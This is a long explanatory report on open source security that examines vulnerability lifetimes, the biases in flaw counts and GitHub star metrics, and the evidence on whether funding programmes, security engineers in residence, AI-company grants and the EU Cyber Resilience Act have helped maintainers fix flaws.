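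Flaws can last for years even in popular software, so many eyes do not always find them quickly. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured the lifetimes of flaws in 11 open source projects. The average was about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. Both projects are very widely used, so use alone cannot explain the difference. Google pays people to look for flaws in Chromium, while OpenSSL had almost no paid staff for its first 15 years. OpenSSL's code is also older, so its flaws have had more time to go unnoticed.

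The Linux kernel has more developers than almost any other open source project, but its flaws lasted about five years on average in both 2010 and 2016. codeblog (2016), a programmer's blog, calculated that flaws rated high in severity had lasted an average of 6.4 years and those rated low 5.0 years, so the high-severity flaws were not found sooner.

These long averages come partly from a few very old flaws. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) reports that a 2017 study found the median lifetime of security bugs in each project, and that the median of those figures was 438 days. The typical flaw may therefore be much younger than the averages suggest, though some last much longer, as OpenSSL's flaws from 1998 did.

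Continued searching for flaws does make software more secure. Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the operating system OpenBSD for 22 years and the browser Firefox for nine in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable, although today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. But *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* reports that fuzzing did not significantly reduce how long memory flaws stayed in the code. A new tool may at first find flaws that are years old, which would keep the average lifetime high even while the code improves.

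Raymond's claim therefore seems true in a limited form. People eventually find most bugs if enough skilled people search for them, but a project with millions of users does not have millions of people searching. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) adds that there will always be more flaws to find if someone provides enough resources to look for them.

### Why counts of flaws mislead

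Suppose two projects each have 100 flaws. Searchers find 10 in project A and 60 in project B, and the maintainers fix those flaws. A public database would then list six times as many flaws for project B, so someone comparing the records might choose project A, which has 90 flaws left, over project B, which has 40.

More people search popular projects for flaws, so more of their flaws are likely to be found. A study that counted known flaws would therefore make popular software look less secure, even if the code was equally good everywhere. OpenSSL's count of known flaws rose sharply after Heartbleed, while its developers were repairing the code.

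The same problem affects studies of lifespans, which can include only flaws that somebody found. Suppose searchers find only the 10 easiest flaws in project A, after two years on average. In project B, they find the 10 easiest just as quickly, then another 50 after an average of five years. The average lifespan of known flaws is then two years in project A and four and a half in project B. Project B looks more than twice as slow to fix flaws, though its maintainers may be just as quick and it has had far more flaws fixed. This effect alone could produce the weak correlation that Rabbi and colleagues found.

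Publishing habits distort counts as well. According to *Risk Report*, tbm's post about Red Hat's figures for 2005 to 2011, Red Hat requests a CVE for every vulnerability it fixes, including those its own staff find, but many other vendors do not. Red Hat's security team therefore warned against using its numbers to compare operating systems. Shi and colleagues found that the density of known flaws was almost ten times as high in Firefox as in OpenBSD. Code quality may explain some of that gap, but a browser and a specialist operating system are also unlikely to have the same number of people searching them for flaws.

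Counts of flaws are more useful when researchers also know how hard people looked for them and when each one entered the code. A surge in discoveries of old flaws may only be a backlog, as at OpenSSL, but regularly finding flaws in recent code suggests that reviewers are missing mistakes now.

### Stars and better measures of use

Researchers also need to measure popularity, and GitHub stars are the easiest number to get. But stars can be bought, and they partly reflect fashion. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) found that stars on AI projects posted to the forum Hacker News rose strongly after the release of ChatGPT.

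He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, looked for signs of bought stars in GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024. They searched for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30 days. They found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them.

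Nobody can confirm from public data that a star is fake, so the study checked its method in other ways. The method detected 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign, and 90% of the projects it flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of the deleted projects it had flagged seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Among the flagged projects still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

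In July 2024, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. Fake stars made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month, so they probably do not explain the totals of very popular projects such as OpenClaw, but they distort comparisons among smaller projects much more. He et al. matched some of the campaigns to 738 published packages. Half of these packages had at least 380 stars, yet about 70% had no other package depending on them. The purchased stars attracted real attention for less than two months.

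Better measures count use directly, but each suits a different kind of software.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses or inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Accounts that bookmarked a project | Includes bought stars and people who never used the software |
| Downloads | Copies fetched from a registry | Automated builds fetch the same file many times |
| Dependents | Other public packages that need the software | Misses private software and programs that people run directly |
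| Internet scans | Installations that answer from outside | Misses machines behind a firewall |

For a library, the number of direct and indirect dependents is probably the best guide to how far a flaw can spread. Log4j mattered far more by that measure than its download rank suggested. OpenClaw is a program people run directly, not a library, so a count of dependents would miss nearly all its users. Internet scans give a better idea of how many people a flaw in it could harm. Download counts are useful for tracking one project over time, as long as people keep building software the same way.

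To test directly whether a shortage of maintainers slows fixes, researchers would need a good measure of each project's use, its number of active maintainers, and the dates when each vulnerability was reported and its fix was released. The report dates are the hardest to get because most reports are private. Some are available, since *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* studies the time between report and disclosure in a varied set of projects. Nobody seems to have combined these dates with counts of users and maintainers.

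## Which funding and institutional responses have helped

Since Heartbleed, companies, foundations and governments have tried to help overstretched projects with money, staff, audits and, in the EU, a law. Those running these programmes mostly publish counts, such as grants paid or flaws fixed, which do not show what maintainers would have managed without help. Comparing a project before and after it receives help gives better evidence, especially if the comparison includes similar projects that received none. The table shows the strongest evidence for each main response.

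| Response | What it supplies | Strongest evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, the fund started after Heartbleed | Salaries and audits | Before-and-after figures for OpenSSL |
| Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers | Payments tied to security practices | Comparison with a loosely defined group of other projects |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body | Contracts for specific work, and audits | Build times at Log4j before and after |
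| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | Small grants and training | Counts of activity |
| Security engineers in residence | Staff | Drupal's advisories before and after |
| Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme | Audits by security firms | Share of reported flaws that maintainers fixed |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Legal duties | Too new to judge |

### Do paid projects do better?

The main comparison of funded and unfunded projects is *O$$ security*, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published in April 2024. One of its three authors headed a research lab at Chainguard, a company that sells patched copies of open source software. *O$$ security* checked the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI and on npm for signs of general funding, such as GitHub sponsorship, payments from Tidelift or donations through the fundraising site Open Collective. It then compared funded and unfunded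 projects using Scorecard, an automated OpenSSF tool that rates a project from 0 to 10 on practices such as testing changes and signing releases.

Researchers who examined whether more money means better security answered "kind of". Python projects funded through Tidelift, Open Collective or an organisation's GitHub sponsorship had security scores at least about one point higher than unfunded projects. On npm, the link was clear only for Open Collective and organisational sponsorship. Sponsorship of individual developers was associated with little or no difference. Projects with several sources of money scored higher than those with one.

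The researchers warned that well-run projects may be better at attracting money. The data came from a single point in time, so it could not show whether the money or the good practices came first. Some Scorecard points are also easy to earn. Tidelift required its projects to have a security policy, and Scorecard awards points for a policy file with the right name. Scorecard does not measure how long vulnerability reports wait, so the study cannot show whether funding reduced a capacity gap.

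In a 2023 study described by the Atlantic Council, Tidelift paid the maintainers of 26 projects to improve certain Scorecard results and followed the projects for 20 months. Their scores rose steadily, while the average for a group of other packages stayed flat or fell. But Tidelift measured the same results it had paid maintainers to improve, it did not clearly define the comparison group, and its business depended on the idea that paying maintainers works. Of the maintainers in the study, 55% were neutral about continuing the work without the payments or unlikely to do so, so some of the gains may have depended on the payments.

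Tidelift's *New report from Atlantic Council* also publicised the think tank's findings. Neither study tested whether paid projects fix vulnerabilities sooner. The Atlantic Council's researchers thought a randomised trial would be the best way to settle the question, but costly and awkward to run. A fund with more suitable applicants than grants could run a cheap version by choosing recipients by lot and comparing their fix times with those of the other applicants a year later.

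### The Core Infrastructure Initiative and its successor

The Core Infrastructure Initiative is best known for paying two OpenSSL developers. Its first grants, which the Linux Foundation announced about a month after the launch, also went to OpenSSH, the login software that the xz backdoor later targeted, and to NTP, which synchronises computers' clocks. The initiative paid the Open Crypto Audit Project to audit OpenSSL. An advisory board that included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the kernel developer Alan Cox helped choose the projects.

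According to OpenForum Europe (2015), 19 companies had committed almost $4 million. The Initiative also started a badge for projects that assessed themselves against a list of good security practices. In January 2020 it began partnering with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) on audits, according to the Linux Foundation's *New Collaboration Brings Increased Open Source Security Support* (2020).

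Walden's study provides before-and-after figures for OpenSSL, where salaries, publicity and new volunteers arrived together. It did not cover NTP or OpenSSH, so it does not show how the grants to those projects worked out.

In 2014 the Linux Foundation said the Initiative's ultimate aim was to prevent crises like Heartbleed. The Initiative did not prevent Log4Shell, which became public more than seven years after the first grants, when Log4j's maintainers still had no significant funding. Lists of critical projects had left Log4j out, and a fund that relies on such lists will overlook the same projects. This failure is easier to see than any success, because nobody can count the crises the grants may have prevented.

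The Initiative ended as a separate body in August 2020. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021) explains that three overlapping efforts, one founded by GitHub's security researchers and another by Google and others, merged into OpenSSF because they expected to make more progress together. Grants had largely paid for the Initiative, while membership in the Linux Foundation would support its successor, according to an OpenSSF Q&A.

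OpenSSF's first results were free courses, Scorecard, a tool for estimating how critical a project is, and a survey of nearly 1,200 contributors. In January 2021, paying individual critical projects was still on its list of possible future work. Log4Shell came 16 months after the merger that formed OpenSSF. Courses and tools can reach far more projects than salaries can, but volunteers still have to find time to use them.

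### Alpha-Omega, the Sovereign Tech Agency and GitHub

Alpha-Omega, a fund linked to OpenSSF, brought back direct grants in 2022. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, according to an automated news summary on aitoolsjp, which averages about $285,000 each. Some of the money has paid for audits. Recent ones listed by Alpha-Omega cover Mbed TLS, an encryption library, and vLLM, which runs language models on servers.

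Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency mostly pays for defined work. Besides the Log4j contract of €596,160 and the audit of PHP, it paid for an audit of the programming language Scala, which found no critical or major flaws, according to the newsletter OSS Funded's *Issue #10* (2026). In January 2024, the non-profit Drupal Association (2024) announced a $300,000 contract with the agency. The work covered security audits and automatic updates protected against tampering, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency. Few funders pay for anything that helps users install fixes, though installation was the slowest stage in several of the cases here.

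The money greatly sped up Log4j's releases but did not end its shortage of maintainers. The PHP audit finished long before anyone fixed the flaw discovered because of it. A contract for defined work pays for a result the funder can check, but it may end before the maintainers have dealt with every problem the work uncovered.

*An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024) examined all 68 projects listed on two funders' websites in November 2024, 44 funded by the Sovereign Tech Agency and 24 through OpenSSF. The funders favoured tools for distributing packages, network and encryption libraries, programming languages and low-level parts of operating systems. Ten of the projects had no security purpose. The study relied on the funders' descriptions, so it shows what they considered important but not whether the funding worked.

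Ruohonen and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a project's size, complexity and accumulated shortcuts may affect its security more than the number of people working on it. The case of Ingress NGINX supports this, since its developers concluded that extra maintainers could not make the design safe.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives each project about $10,000 and a short security course. GitHub reported in August 2025 that 71 projects had taken part and fixed more than 1,100 problems flagged by its scanner. That figure does not show how many of the problems maintainers would have fixed anyway, or how many attackers could have exploited.

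### Security engineers in residence

A grant often does little for a maintainer who already has a job and cannot take on more paid work. In May 2026 Alpha-Omega began paying for security engineers to work in open source communities instead. By late autumn, it had 26 engineers in residence across 11 communities, including PHP, Rust, Node.js, Ruby, FreeBSD, Drupal and the Linux kernel, according to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*. They check reports, help write fixes and handle sudden surges in work. The first contracts ran for six months, and Alpha-Omega renewed the programme for six more.

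Each community's own organisation contracts its engineers, so it can choose people the maintainers already trust, unlike the strangers who offered to help Ingress NGINX at the end. However, the programme only helps communities that have an organisation able to sign a contract, which lone maintainers such as Collin and Wellnhofer did not have.

Alpha-Omega's page also gives four activity figures for a six-month period: about 7,300 findings validated, sorted or fixed, 2,500 engagements with projects, 380 requests for help from maintainers, and 570 guides, advisories and reusable procedures. Alpha-Omega extrapolated all four from surveys that each covered two weeks. The 7,300 findings would come to about 11 per engineer per week. That total counts confirmed findings the same as fixed ones, so it doesn't show how much work maintainers still had to do.

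OSTIF's part of the programme has a clearer target. Six researchers are working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues, so the number still open would directly measure progress.

Erlang, a programming language used in telephone networks and messaging systems, has the most dramatic figures. Its community published one CVE in January 2026 and 80 in August. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026) traces the increase to April, when the developer Peter Ullrich found a flaw in the code with an AI tool. He and Jonatan Männchen, the foundation's head of security, then searched the most important packages. Männchen had been building up the community's security organisation since January 2025. Both the organisation and the first discovery came before the programme, and most of the growth in CVEs came from people searching harder.

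### Drupal's 256 advisories

Drupal has published the most detailed account of what such a grant paid for. In June 2026 the Drupal Association started an initiative with Alpha-Omega to help the project's volunteer Security Team. It did not hire one full-time engineer, because Drupal does not let engineers approve their own fixes and one engineer would probably have found flaws faster than volunteers could review the patches (Farriss, *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*).

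Suppose a funded engineer could write ten patches a week but volunteers could review only four, so the backlog grew by six a week. If the same money bought six patches and two more reviews, the project would finish six patches a week instead of four, with no backlog.

The association divided the grant among several part-time roles. Drew Webber scans the code and writes patches. Greg Knaddison and Michael Hess, who were already on the Security Team, review the patches, and the grant pays for part of the work they used to do for free. Neil Drumm works on the servers that build and distribute Drupal's packages. In six weeks the group contributed to more than 10 advisories and CVEs and resolved 10 security issues. It had promised to resolve at least eight in six months.

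Advisories then rose sharply, with 256 from June to October compared with 250 in the previous 30 months (Farriss, 2026, *256 Advisories in Five Months*).

| Period in 2026 | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | About 8 a month |
| June | 28 |
| July and August together | 48 |
| September | 74 |
| October | 106 |

The team published about six times as many advisories a month as before, which would have been difficult if it had been stuck in triage. An advisory comes at the end of the process, so this increase is better evidence of work done than a rise in reports would be. But the figures do not cover how many reports were still waiting or how long each took, so the queue may have grown even as output rose.

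An advisory doesn't always bring a fix either. TheDropTimes' *Ten Drupal Contrib Advisories Split Between Fixes and Unsupported Projects* reports that only five of the ten advisories published on 22 July announced a repaired version. The other five warned users to remove add-ons with known, unfixed flaws. If half of the 256 advisories were warnings like these, fixes would still have averaged about 26 a month, roughly three times the old monthly total for all advisories. But that proportion comes from one day and may not hold for the rest.

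The group also had access to Anthropic's AI tools, and four volunteers became full members of the Security Team in October, according to the Drupal Security Team (2026). WordPress, Drupal's larger rival, describes a similar rise in reports in *The Core Security Initiative*. Monthly WordPress figures for reports, fixes and waiting times would give Drupal a basis for comparison. The grant probably helped, because it paid for reviews that would otherwise have held up fixes, but nobody can say how many of the 256 advisories depended on it.

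Releasing fixes was the next bottleneck. Jason (2026), in *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall*, reports that one day of security releases in November 2025 needed 39 sets of changes and ran past its scheduled time. Drupal's release managers calculated that six advisories affecting seven maintained versions could need up to 86 sets. The funded group could shorten the review queue, but somebody still had to test and package every version, and money for release management was shrinking.

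In November 2026 Drupal shortened security support for most minor releases from 12 months to eight, starting in 2027. According to *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain* (Abbas, 2026), this should cut the work of adapting core fixes to older versions by about 30%. The Security Team and release managers cited both the number of reports and their funding. Site owners will have about two months, down from about six, to move to a new minor release before the old one stops getting security fixes.

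Some site owners will not install security fixes in time. According to the Drupal Security Team's *Drupal core* (2026), Drupal fixed a flaw on 18 November that could let an attacker take over a site by rerunning its installer, and by the following evening the team had received a report that attackers were exploiting it.

### Money and models from AI companies

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open source security, about three times the Core Infrastructure Initiative's initial funding pool. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. AWS said it is meant to help projects deal with a surge of security reports written by or with AI.

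The $12.5 million is enough to pay for a good deal of triage. At $100 an hour, roughly what a good programmer's time cost OpenSSL in 2014, it would buy 125,000 hours. If each report took six hours, a plausible figure for curl, that would cover about 20,800 reports, four times the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November. It would not cover the nearly 38,000 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced. The money also has to pay for other things, and finding people who know the code would be harder than paying them.

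AI companies also give away access to their models. The EU-based Eclipse Foundation (2026), which hosts development tools, joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing through Alpha-Omega at the start. It also received a grant for one of its security engineers to work with AI tools. OpenAI offers maintainers of widely used projects credits for its models and, in some cases, its tool for finding flaws. PHP's experience suggests that projects with access to a strong model also need specialists to direct it.

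OpenAI's Patch the Planet also supplies specialists from security firms, who audit open source projects and send maintainers findings that people have already checked. Calif's work on PHP and Trail of Bits' audit of OpenClaw were both part of the programme. By November, maintainers had fixed 24% of the flaws it reported, about twice the share for Anthropic's reports. The two programmes covered different projects over different periods, so the comparison does not show that OpenAI's approach is twice as good.

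Critics object that the donors are helping with a problem they partly created. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) calls the grants a genuine start, but asks AI companies for restraint and more openness about the flaws they find. In June, Anthropic had published details for only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its public list of flaws. The article also argues that companies should not use open source projects as a testing ground for their models or as advertising to win business customers.

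The donors emphasize the support they give. Anthropic's head of security, quoted by the Linux Foundation, argued that the best way to improve security is to work directly with maintainers and give them resources. AWS pointed out that models were beginning to find bugs in critical code faster than human researchers could. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which does not sell AI models, added that communities cannot ignore these tools because attackers can use them too.

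The last point is a good reason to search for flaws, but it does not determine how fast to report them. A company can control the reports its own staff submit, for example by scanning projects only when their maintainers ask. It has much less control over reports from its customers, and AI companies' customers sent most of the reports of invented flaws that curl received in 2025. If the companies limited their own reports, that would therefore remove only part of the load, and money for triage would still be useful.

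Other companies have formed groups to share the work of fixing vulnerabilities. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists five that started between May and July, including Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation, and Lightwell, to which IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion. Lightwell's stated purpose is to serve Red Hat's business customers. Its fixes will help everyone only if its developers send them back to the original projects and those projects' maintainers have time to review them.

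In a Linux Foundation statement on Akrites's launch, Citi's head of security said the group would find and fix vulnerabilities and share proposed patches. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. So far, the only public evidence for most of these efforts is launch announcements. The OpenSSL team told Poireault in August that its security inbox was receiving about 70 messages a month, up from about nine.

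### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes companies that sell products responsible for the open source code inside them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are using a flaw in their products. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If a router company learned on Monday morning that attackers were using a flaw in its routers' copy of OpenSSL, it would have to warn the authorities by Tuesday morning and provide details by Thursday morning. Reporting tells more people about a flaw that may have no fix, but the added risk is smaller than in PHP's embargo because attackers already know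 about the flaw.

A foundation that supports but does not sell open source software intended for commercial use can count as an open source steward. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software they help develop, but they do not face the Act's fines. Volunteers who do not sell their software have no duties as manufacturers, and they cannot be stewards because the law defines stewards as organisations. People like Collin and Wellnhofer therefore avoid the Act's paperwork, but they get no money from it.

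A rule about components could indirectly help lone maintainers. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in open source code inside its product will have to tell whoever maintains that code and share any fix it has written. Many companies now patch their own copies and never tell the project, so this rule could bring maintainers both fixes and people who understand the code.

The rule could also bring maintainers more email. If 50 manufacturers find the same flaw in a library with the same scanner, its maintainer might receive 50 reports. If five of those include a patch, the maintainer has to compare them before choosing one. Whether the rule helps will depend on how well companies check for earlier reports.

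The first visible effects concern paperwork. Manufacturers will have to show that they chose their components carefully, and the easiest way to get evidence is to ask the maintainers. According to OSS Funded, OpenSSF argued in the spring of 2026 that companies should instead rely on machine-readable security information that projects choose to publish, and that legal responsibility should stay with the companies. OpenSSF also urged companies to support projects with money and engineers.

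The EU has set up funds to help organisations comply with its new security laws, but Ruohonen and colleagues found that the funds excluded open source projects. The laws give companies a reason to pay for maintenance but do not require them to, and some may find it cheaper to replace a library or buy a patched copy from a firm like Chainguard.

Three months of reporting is too short to show whether manufacturers fix flaws sooner. The reports could eventually help show this, because they will record when a company learned of an exploited flaw and when a fix became available. If the authorities publish these dates anonymously, researchers could compare products built on well-staffed projects with those that depend on one or two volunteers.
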